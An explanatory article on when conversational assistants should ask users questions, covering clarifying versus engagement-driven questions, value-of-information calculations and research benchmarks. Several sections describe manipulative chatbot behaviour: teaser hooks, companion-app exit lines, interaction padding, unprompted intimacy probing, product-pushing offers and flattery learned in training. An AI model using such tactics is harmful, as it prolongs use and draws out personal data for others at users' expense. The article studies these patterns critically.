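# When a conversational assistant should ask users about themselves

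## Why an assistant asks about the user

A conversational assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language, by text or voice. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a given text is likely to continue. Assistants mostly answer users, but they also ask them about their circumstances, preferences and feelings. Some of these questions help the assistant give better help, some make the conversation more pleasant, and some mainly keep users typing and revealing more about themselves.

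Suppose a user writes only "make me a plan to run 10 km." The assistant might reply, "Have you had a knee injury?" because a runner with a bad knee needs a slower build-up and perhaps a visit to a physiotherapist first. This is a clarifying question, one whose answer the assistant needs in order to choose a better response. Guessing can do more harm in other tasks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

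The assistant might instead ask, "What made you take up running?" Most answers (a new year, a persuasive friend, boredom) wouldn't change the plan. A rapport question like this one is meant to show interest or make the exchange pleasant, whether or not it helps with a task.

An engagement-driven question is one whose main effect or purpose is to prolong use or to draw out personal data for someone other than the user. For example, an assistant might reply, "Want to know the one mistake most runners make?" It could have named the mistake in about as many words, but the user now has to send another message to get it. Such teasers became familiar to ChatGPT users in 2026. Companion apps use a similar line when a user tries to leave, such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing..." *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) attributes the pull of these lines to an information gap,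 a hint of something missing that makes people curious.

### Why the wording does not settle the kind

An assistant may ask "What made you take up running?" for reasons other than rapport. The user may answer that a doctor ordered exercise after a heart scare, or that a friend has entered them for a race in nine weeks, and then the running plan has to change. The question is a clarifying one if the assistant asks it to catch such cases. The same question is engagement-driven in a fitness app that is funded by advertising, adds the answer to a marketing profile and gives every user the same plan.

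The grammatical form of a user's message doesn't always match its purpose either. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), which classifies what people type to chatbots, separates "Is Madonna Italian?" from "Can you write an essay?" because the second is an instruction in the form of a question. Anyone who sorts an assistant's questions needs the same caution. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions from four public collections of conversations into types that include requests for missing context, repairs of ambiguous wording, prompts to continue and privacy probing. Its classifier received each question along with the user's previous message and the assistant's whole reply. Even so, the classifier's disagreements with human annotators mainly involved sensitive, leading or confusing questions, where the purpose matters most.

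Many questions have more than one purpose. In *AURA*, Tang and Shang (2025) used a language model to label 467 questions from a chatbot that surveyed people about life on a university campus, and about 65% of the questions had more than one intent. For example, "Thank you for sharing. Could you tell me more about that specific example?" is polite and also asks for more detail. A label for such a question can give only its main purpose.

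### Three checks

One check before asking a question is its answer dependence, the degree to which different answers would change what the assistant does next. Estimating it involves listing the likely answers, sketching the reply to each, and comparing the sketches. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Is That Clear?* when preparing an experiment on everyday decisions. They generated three candidate questions for each of 18 choices, and two researchers rated whether each question drew out a preference that could affect the choice. For installing a smart lock, the unknown preference was whether people would fit the lock themselves or have someone do it, and the two answers call for different arrangements. Google's *Questions*, a guide for designers of conversational products, also advises them not to ask a question if they are "not prepared to handle" the answer.

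Applied carelessly, this check lets the teaser through. "Yes" produces the runners' mistake and "no" does not, so the answer does change what happens next. The remedy is to compare the reply after the answer with the best reply the assistant could have given without asking. The knee question still passes, since no single plan suits both runners. The teaser fails, because the assistant had everything it needed from the start. (Whether a question that passes is worth the interruption is a further matter, which depends on the size of the improvement and the cost of asking.)

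The check also fails in the other direction, because answer dependence measures a question's use to the assistant and misses what the person gets from answering. Suppose a user who wants to be listened to writes that their running partner of ten years has died, and the assistant asks, "What was she like to run with?" No answer would change any plan or advice, yet the question may be the most useful line in the reply. Questions that prompt users to examine their own reasoning are similar. Borah and colleagues give the example "What assumption are you making here?", where much of the value can lie in the user's thinking and little in what the assistant does afterwards. The 50 people in their human study mostly preferred a direct answer over a question of any type, but they were more receptive to questions when the user had brought a dilemma or a creative task.

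An answer can also be valuable for the wrong reason. For example, the user's income is very useful to a system that chooses which loan to advertise. Another check is therefore who benefits from the answer. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven manipulative patterns in chatbot replies, two of which directly concern questions. "Interaction padding" means needless length or surplus follow-up questions that prolong the exchange while looking helpful. "Unprompted intimacy probing" means raising personal or introspective topics that the user did not bring up, which can draw out sensitive disclosures while seeming caring. The definitions do not require the manipulation to be deliberate, since outsiders often cannot tell whether it was designed or arose by accident in training.

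Users do not reliably make this check themselves. Only 19 of the 34 participants recognized the padding when Shi and colleagues showed it to them, although that scenario used a long-winded answer to a simple coding bug, so the result is better evidence about verbosity than about questions. Users may also mistrust a legitimate question. One participant recalled a chatbot that unexpectedly asked a personal question about their boss during a conversation about careers, which left them wary of intrusions, but such a question could easily be a clarifying one in that setting. Transcripts do not show how the company handles the answer afterwards.

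A friendly question can please the user and also benefit the provider by lengthening the visit, so rapport and engagement are hard to separate. *DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative behavior in language models, classifies attempts to foster friendship as "user retention" when they draw people into needlessly long interactions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for hooks such as cliffhangers and withheld information, makes an exception for users who explicitly asked for a chatty friend or companion. The exception respects those users' choice, but it also excludes from the test the people a companion app has the most reason to retain.

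The last check is whether the assistant could openly state its reason for asking. "I'm asking because an old injury would change how fast the plan builds up" takes one sentence and helps the user answer well. "I'm asking to be friendly" is a little stiff but harmless. "I left out the mistake so that you would write again" fails the check, because admitting the tactic would undermine it. The check is limited because a language model can produce a respectable reason for almost any question. "So that I can tailor my advice" could justify asking about a knee injury, a salary or a marriage. The check therefore works better for a developer who knows why the question is there than for a user who can rely only on the assistant's explanation.

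A chatbot can also be open about asking questions that benefit someone other than the user, as the campus survey shows. Tang and Shang's newer chatbot chooses its next question to raise a score for the respondent's replies. The score goes up with length, emotional language, specific detail and first-person pronouns, which stand in for self-disclosure. These questions are engagement-driven by the definition above, but a respondent who has knowingly opened a survey has accepted that the answers serve the university, and the chatbot can say plainly what it is doing. Someone who opens an assistant for a running plan has not accepted this, so the same scoring rule would be harder to justify there.

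### Closing offers and safety questions

A closing offer is a final line that proposes more help, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a calendar?" after a running plan. Borah and colleagues classify a similar line, "Would you like me to continue?", as engagement maintenance, and many closing offers belong in that category. But some are considerate. Many runners don't want a calendar, and offering one instead of including it saves them from scrolling past it. If the assistant leaves out the rest days and then offers to add them, however, it has held back part of what the user requested. The difference depends on whether the offered material belonged in the original answer.

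Who gains also matters here. In one example from their study, Shi and colleagues wrote two replies to a user who asks what color of light helps with falling asleep. Both replies close with an offer of help in nearly the same words, but the neutral one offers to help set up the lights the user already owns, while the manipulative one lists products with prices and offers to help choose one within the user's budget.

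A safety question such as "How old are you?" is borderline for other reasons. It sounds like data collection, but a plan for a 14-year-old should differ from a plan for an adult, and the user's age can change the rules for the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A teenager who answers truthfully may get less of what they wanted, which gives them a reason to lie and makes the answer less informative than it looks. An age question counts as clarifying so long as the assistant uses the answer to choose its response. If the answer also goes into an advertising profile, the user would need to know about that second purpose.

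When a user may be at risk of self-harm, their answer to a question can change whether the requested reply is appropriate. If a user says they want to run until there is nothing left of them, asking "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" matters more than asking about their weekly mileage. The user did not request that conversation and may resent it. The question still passes all the checks, provided that "benefit" means the user's interests and not only what they asked for, and an assistant can explain why it asked without embarrassment.

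### Where the questions come from

A language model trained only to predict text will continue a request in any plausible way, including with further requests. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on preferences. The model writes two or more replies to the same request, and a person or another model marks the better one. Developers usually use these marks to build a reward model, which predicts which reply a judge would favor, and then adjust the assistant until its replies score higher. When people supply the marks, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* said the company would use its written rules as guidelines for the people who do this work, and one of those rules was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a variant in which Claude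 wrote two responses to each invented scenario and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Preference training can also make an assistant ask questions without anyone having decided that it should, because if judges tend to prefer replies that end with a friendly question, the assistant learns to write more such replies. Shi and colleagues describe flattery arising in the same way.

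A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before a conversation begins. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web and mobile apps start every conversation with one, to supply current information and encourage certain behaviors. These instructions can limit or require questions. One prompt that Anthropic has published tells Claude to try to avoid asking more than one question per response. A shoe shop that builds an assistant on a company's model could instruct it to ask every visitor for their size and budget. According to OpenAI, users may not be aware of such instructions and may have different goals from the developer. The same model can therefore ask different questions in two apps, and users may not know why.

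Some products have a memory that stores facts from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones, which can make a question unnecessary. Google's guide gives the example of an ambiguous flower order, where the assistant should ask what the customer wants unless they have bought pink roses for their mother before. Similarly, a stored note about a knee injury would let the assistant go straight to the gentler plan, although the knee may have healed since the note was saved.

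Memory also makes the benefit of an answer harder to judge, because the assistant can use the answer long after the request that prompted it. What a user disclosed for a running plan in March can shape a reply about health insurance in October, a use they did not have in mind when they answered. In a scenario from Shi and colleagues' study, an assistant used details from earlier in a conversation to draw personal inferences. One participant called this a violation of privacy because the assistant knew "too much detail".

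### How often people bring personal decisions

People ask assistants about personal decisions, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. To measure how often, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. Of those 38,000 conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

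Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public, and the classifier will have mislabeled some conversations. The definition also leaves out requests for objective information, so someone who asks how long a torn ligament takes to heal while privately deciding about surgery would not count. A fact about the user would probably change the best answer in more than 6% of conversations.

In conversations about relationships, the assistant usually has only one person's account. Anthropic's example of a bad reply agrees, on that evidence alone, that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. A clarifying question could bring out more of what the user knows, but the assistant would still be missing the partner's side.

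## Weighing a question against its cost

Even when an answer would change what the assistant does, it may not be worth the trouble of getting it. Designers of office software faced this problem well before today's chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read each email a user opened and could help schedule any meeting mentioned in it. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step.) LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or open the calendar and draft one. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 sample messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something.

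Each option has a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. Opening the calendar, for example, has a high utility if the user wanted an appointment and a low one if not. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the right move is worth 1, the wrong move 0, and asking first 0.8 in either case, because it leads to the right move after a small interruption. If the user wants an appointment with probability *p*, acting is worth *p* and doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*. LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 20%, act when it is above 80%, and ask in between.

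These thresholds can change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers someone more when they are focused on another task, so the threshold for acting should be higher then. Users could also set the utilities or the thresholds. LookOut's question disappeared after a while if the user ignored it, and it stayed longer when the user seemed more likely to want the service.

LookOut only had to decide whether to ask about a single service. A conversational assistant can ask about almost anything, so it also needs a way to compare questions.

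### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected improvement in the response from learning the answer, before subtracting the cost of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which tests when a question helps most during a long task, traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. For a question with possible answers *a*, the formula is:

value of the question = Σ P(*a*) × (best expected utility given *a*) − (best expected utility without asking)

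P(*a*) is the probability that the user gives answer *a*, and the sum runs over all the answers. The "best" response is the one with the highest expected utility, given what the assistant knows at that point. The assistant should ask the question if its value exceeds the burden on the user in time, effort, delay and disclosure.

Suppose 20% of users who want a plan to run 10 km have a knee injury, and the assistant can write a standard plan or a cautious one. The utilities in this table are invented for illustration.

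| | Healthy user | Injured user | Expected utility, 20% injured | Expected utility, 2% injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan | 10 | −20 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Cautious plan | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 5 | 9.0 | 9.9 |

If 20% of users have an injury and the assistant doesn't ask about it, its best choice is the cautious plan, which is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 on average. If it asks, it can give healthy users the standard plan and injured users the cautious one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The question is worth the difference, 3.2. If only 2% of users have an injury, the standard plan is worth 9.4 without asking and asking raises this to 9.9, so the question is worth 0.5. If the inconvenience of being asked subtracts 1 point, the assistant should ask when 20% of users have an injury but not when 2% do.

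The question is most valuable, at about 3.4, when roughly 14% of users are injured, because the two plans are then equally good guesses. When 50% are injured, the assistant is most unsure about the knee, but the question is worth only 2. The cautious plan is clearly the safer guess in that case, so asking only spares healthy users a plan that is too slow. An assistant that asks about whatever it is least sure of will therefore sometimes choose the wrong question.

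If every answer leads to the same response, the question has no task value. Suppose the user wants a running playlist, and the assistant's best playlist is worth 7 to healthy users and 4 to injured ones. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 whether or not the assistant asks about the knee. The answer would help predict how much the user will enjoy the playlist, but it wouldn't change what the assistant does. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Before costs, learning an answer never lowers the expected utility of an assistant that picks the best of a fixed set of responses, and it adds nothing if the assistant would respond the same way regardless.

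The value of a question also depends on what the user wants the result for. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The kind of wood in the table hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a great deal in a picture for a furniture catalog.

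### Estimating the value during a conversation

Because a real assistant has no table of probabilities and utilities, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had the language model estimate the probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each possible user intention. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is, updates those probabilities as if it had received that answer, and estimates how good its best action would be. The assistant asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a fixed cost per question, and otherwise acts. The questions were yes/no or multiple choice, which kept the number of possible answers small.

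Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from real doctor-patient chats, recommending a flight, and shopping from a vague request. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also took the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and in one example the method kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped.

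Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extended the calculation to open-ended questions and answers. One of their test questions, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. Their method, REVOIR, has the model propose five readings of the request and score how well each fits the conversation. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve a user who meant each reading. It then writes five candidate questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user who meant each reading, rescores the readings, drafts a new answer and scores that answer. It asks the best question only if the resulting score, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the score for answering immediately.

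The cost of a message depends on its length. In one setting, assistant messages of up to 100 words and user messages of up to 50 words have no cost. Above those limits, the cost rises steadily to 1, the score of a perfect answer, at double the limit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the limits to represent users with more or less patience.

They tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when its first answer was final:

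| Method | Questions asked | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Ask to reduce uncertainty, loosest limits | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Reason step by step, ask at will | 3.8 | 0.541 |

The first two questions improved correctness by 0.042, and the next three or four added only 0.016. The version that asked questions to reduce uncertainty worked like REVOIR but did not account for whether a more certain belief would improve the answer. It asked far more questions than REVOIR and improved correctness less. However, the model that simply reasoned and asked whenever it chose scored about as well as REVOIR did at moderate limits, so REVOIR hardly improved the answers with this small model. With the larger GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was more accurate than every version of that simpler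 approach.

The second test was household planning, in which a simulated robot cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Always asking also scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR. Choosing good questions and using the answers well mattered more here than asking often.

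Simulated users may exaggerate the need for clarification. When nine people reviewed a sample of the factual conversations, they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Most of the answers that only the simulated user rejected did conflict with the intended meaning, so the reviewers may have been lenient or missed the error. Either way, a real user might have ended the conversation satisfied.

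### Choosing questions for a new user

If an assistant knows nothing about a user, it has to base its first estimates on data about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that uses correlations between preferences. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too. CAPE learns these patterns from complete preference profiles before it interacts with the new user.

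CAPE starts with the typical pattern and asks about one preference. It then updates its estimates of all the others using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Next, it usually asks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the user. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the profile to a language model that writes the reply.

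In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both whether they like a conversational tone. The first user strongly does, so CAPE asks about humor next, but the second strongly does not, so it asks about formal definitions instead. CAPE finds all three of each user's preferences. A comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning to ask useful questions, asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

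The main test covered medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. The average user cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 preferences that might apply. Bose and colleagues scored replies on a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE averaged 80.8 and the reinforcement-learning model 68.5, while a model that was only instructed to ask good questions averaged about 25.

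But a baseline that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored about 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added only about 5 points. Carefully chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between that baseline and full knowledge of users' preferences, slightly more than the 21% closed by random questions. Most of CAPE's advantage came from knowing how preferences correlate.

CAPE chooses which questions to ask, but it always asks five. It favors questions that reduce uncertainty, whether or not they would improve the reply. A developer would still have to decide whether 5 points are worth five interruptions, and would also need a collection of complete profiles to learn from.

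### Alternatives to asking

The best response without asking can be much better than a blind guess.

**Inferring from context.** If the user mentions that a physiotherapist told them to start slowly, the probability of an injury might rise from 20% to 90%. The value of the knee question then falls from 3.2 to 0.4, and the assistant can write the cautious plan without asking. Sometimes the missing fact is in a file or an old message. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the choice between searching and asking for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks of many steps. In one example, an agent handling a purchase can search earlier orders for a missing specification or ask the manager. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer, so at some point it is better to ask. If there is a 50% chance that the records hold the answer, and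 each search would find it half the time, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has only a 17% chance.

An assistant may also fill a gap with a default instead of evidence about the user. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from requests to three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The agents' search terms drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. The reports' citations were as accurate as before, but the reports often answered a different question from the one the user meant. Removing the period, place or population that the user cared about did substantial damage, as did replacing technical terms with vague ones. Removing preferences about the answer, such as its format, usually did less damage. An agent that can ask only one question should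 therefore usually ask about the scope.

Instead of asking, the assistant can write the standard plan and state its assumption first: "This assumes you have no injuries. If you do, tell me and I'll change it." Healthy users then get their plan without answering a question, but injured users are safe only if they notice the line and act on it. With the numbers in the table and 1 point deducted for asking, stating the assumption is better than asking only if more than 80% of injured users speak up, even if nothing is deducted for writing back. When just 2% of users are injured, stating the assumption is better even if none of them speak up. OpenAI's rules, as quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), similarly suggest replacing trivial questions with assumptions that the user can correct.

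Wen and colleagues found that reports with stated assumptions often lost more quality than reports in which the agent had not noticed the gap. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions. The researchers suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the gaps that were hardest to fill. Also, the main reason to state an assumption is to let the user correct it, and the test scored each report without giving a user that chance.

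**Covering several cases.** A reply can contain both running plans, or one plan with a short paragraph for people with bad knees. The user has more to read but discloses nothing. This strategy did surprisingly well in a test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had some time to reason, it answered the Santa question by listing the actors from four versions, and such direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. However, the scoring rewarded the benefit of a long answer without penalizing its length. Listing four actors takes a few lines, but including four complete training plans would make it hard for the user to find the one they need.

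An assistant can also answer first and invite correction, since a wrong answer shows the user what it misunderstood and can prompt them to supply the missing information. REVOIR accounts for this by predicting the likely correction and the better answer that would follow. When simulated users could correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B using REVOIR with the loosest word limits asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6. Questions and corrections together came to 3.9 per conversation, and its answers were slightly more accurate. The other methods needed more clarifications than they did when users could not correct answers.

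Guessing works when a mistake is easy to undo. A user can reject a wrong actor's name in seconds, but an injured runner may discover the problem with a standard training plan only after a painful week. An assistant can limit the damage by doing less. When LookOut could not determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. An assistant could give the runner only the first week of the plan, which might be gentle enough for everyone, and ask how their knees feel before writing the rest.

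### Wrong probabilities and unequal costs

The calculation depends on well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things the model calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Suppose an assistant estimates that 2% of runners are injured when the true figure is 20%. It values the knee question at 0.5 and doesn't ask, because asking costs 1. The standard plans it gives out are worth 4 on average, while asking would have been worth 8 after the cost, so the mistake loses 4. If the assistant instead estimates 20% when the true figure is 2%, it asks an unnecessary question and loses only 0.5. An assistant that is unsure of its estimate should therefore lean toward asking here, because wrongly skipping the question loses much more than wrongly asking it.

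Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where errors matter most. Their method also did badly when questions had a high cost. At the highest cost tested on the combined animal and medical task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96 with the method and 0 by never asking. With accurate estimates, this should not happen on average, because the method can always choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated what it would learn from asking.

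Answers can be unreliable too. If one in five injured runners says they are fine, the knee question is worth 2.2 instead of 3.2. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a related problem with simulated users who brushed off one in five questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for this behavior but still gave the most accurate answers when its first answer was final.

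The cost of asking varies even more than the value. Suppose the knee question costs one user 1 point and costs another 5, because she is reading on her phone between meetings. The question is worth 3.2 points, so an assistant that uses the average cost of 3 will ask both users, and the second will be worse off. The cost of disclosure also varies. Many people would freely mention a knee injury but hesitate to mention a pregnancy or an eating disorder, either of which could also change a running plan. Letting users skip a question reduces the harm from a bad estimate, though they still have to read it.

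The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of the burden on the user. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions about pictures that users wanted, and in simulations its questions became 22 to 37 words longer. Yet in their study with 76 people, the trained model produced closer matches to the target picture with fewer questions and in less time overall. Longer questions can save time if they help the model find out what the user wants sooner.

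Asking a question can also mean waiting for the answer, and how much the wait matters depends on what else the assistant can do. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent with other work to finish can do better by asking earlier, because the person can answer while the work continues. But if one person oversees several agents, each question also delays that person's answers to the other agents, a delay that an agent will overlook if it considers only its own task.

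### Questions that pay off only together

Most practical methods estimate the value of one question at a time, as if the assistant had to respond right after the answer, so they can miss useful sequences of questions. Suppose a treadmill plan is 4 points better than an outdoor plan for users who own a treadmill and face icy roads, and 6 points worse for everyone else. Half of users own a treadmill, and half face icy roads, independently. If the assistant learns only that a user owns a treadmill, switching to the treadmill plan has an expected gain of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the assistant keeps the outdoor plan. It would also keep that plan after a "no", so the question is worth nothing by itself. The same is true of the question about ice.

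Together, the two answers identify the quarter of users who should switch, which is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 point on average. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will ask neither, even if both cost almost nothing. It could find the pair by planning several questions ahead, but the number of possible conversations grows very quickly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this as one of the main limits of their method. In simple cases the assistant can ask both questions in one message: "Do you have a treadmill, and are your roads icy at the moment?"

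Training on whole conversations is another way to reward questions that set up later ones. Pranav M R and colleagues did this, but their models still had more trouble learning when to stop than what to ask. When the models could choose how many questions to ask, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details than when they had to ask one question per missing detail.

### Preferences the user has not formed

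The formula works only if the user can answer the question. A new runner may not know whether they prefer interval training, which alternates fast and slow stretches, to steady runs. The choice could strongly affect whether they keep running, but "I don't know" doesn't help the assistant advise them. The question becomes useful if the assistant first explains the difference or suggests trying each for a week.

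*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that this is common and that assistants should help people construct preferences as well as report them. It borrows three categories from economics. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples to judge an "experience" feature, and they need an explanation to judge a "credence" feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell.

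In a test of this idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person saw questions about ten features and could answer them or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The same feature could be easy for one person and hard for another, so a fixed list of which questions need explaining would not suit everyone. However, the study counted any stated preference as a success and did not check whether people would still hold that preference after wearing the sweater.

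Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which an agent talks with a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, from which the shopper picks one. Each shopper had a target item but at first knew only some of their own preferences, and discovered others only when the agent used the right approach for each feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start. When it had to work with the shopper, the shopper ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time.

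Much of the loss came from preferences that questions alone could not bring out. GPT-5.2 and its simulated shoppers succeeded 57.0% of the time when the shoppers could answer any question, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. The five models asked plenty of questions, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm things they had already made clear. The size of the drop partly reflects the test's rules, because the simulated shoppers could learn about fabrics only from the agent, while real shoppers might already know about them or look them up.

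More informative examples helped even without better questions. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones, simulated shoppers became aware of 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Complete descriptions take longer to read, and the test did not account for that time.

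## How often models ask, and what asking gains

Few assistants estimate the value of asking a question before they reply. Whether they ask or answer depends on tendencies learned in training, which researchers have measured mostly by comparing models with people.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of how people and models handle what linguists call grounding, the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other. The researchers took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then labeled both versions for clarifications ("did you mean...?"), follow-up questions that ask for more, and acknowledgments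 such as "I see."

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of messages and the model in 10.8%, while people clarified in 3.1% of messages and the model never did. In one English lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead remarked that leading a class is a big responsibility.

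The 77.5% figure somewhat overstates the shortage of questions because it includes acknowledgments. Follow-up questions alone were 64% less common, and in the English lessons, teachers and the model asked them about equally often. The labels also need careful interpretation, since "Have you had a knee injury?" would probably count as a follow-up in this scheme even though a running plan depends on the answer.

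The model also asked questions at different points than people did. Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Agreement on where to put clarifications averaged 0.23. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask when necessary raised its follow-up rate in the emotional support conversations to 42.3%, well above the human rate, so such an instruction can make a model that asks too little ask too much. Agreement on where to put follow-ups improved from 12 to 26, compared with 36 between two people, but agreement on clarifications fell slightly below chance.

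*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and the users in 6%. Users and assistants have different jobs, though, so people playing the assistant are a fairer comparison. In a third set of conversations, human assistants also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, but the tasks differed, so the match may be a coincidence. A clearer difference was that 45% of the models' turns gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of the human assistants' turns.

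In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people also seldom asked about ambiguous wording, and most of the ambiguity looked like a deliberate way to save effort. When they did ask, they tended to act first and then check whether they had done the right thing. A low rate of asking is a fault only if the answers would have improved the result.

### Rates in newer models

For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues had people discuss their own health questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the 112 conversations that participants shared, 90% of the model's first replies contained no question and 8% contained a clarifying question.

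Models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports 300 sessions in which agents did simulated office work from incomplete instructions and could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but the 52% rate alone doesn't establish that it asked too often, because every task lacked some information. The ideal rate was probably still below 100%, since some of the gaps were harmless.

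In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than the ambiguous programming requests required. Letting a model reason before replying could improve its code, but it did not lead to more questions. In the study of ambiguous references, however, reasoning models asked more than others. The difference may be because a model that reasons about a program can usually find a plausible reading and build on it, while more thought about an ambiguous reference mainly reveals the second meaning.

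### Noticing, choosing and using

Asking helps only if the assistant notices that it lacks information about the user, chooses a question that will get it, and uses the answer. A single score for the final reply doesn't show which of these steps failed.

RIFTS, a test from the 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues, mainly measures whether a model recognizes when to take the initiative. It contains 1,740 opening messages from real ChatGPT users. A trained predictor sorted them by what the user was likely to do after the reply: correct the assistant, clear up a confusion, ask for more, or none of these. A model passes if it takes the matching initiative itself, or just answers when no initiative is needed. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question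 and 2% of the others.

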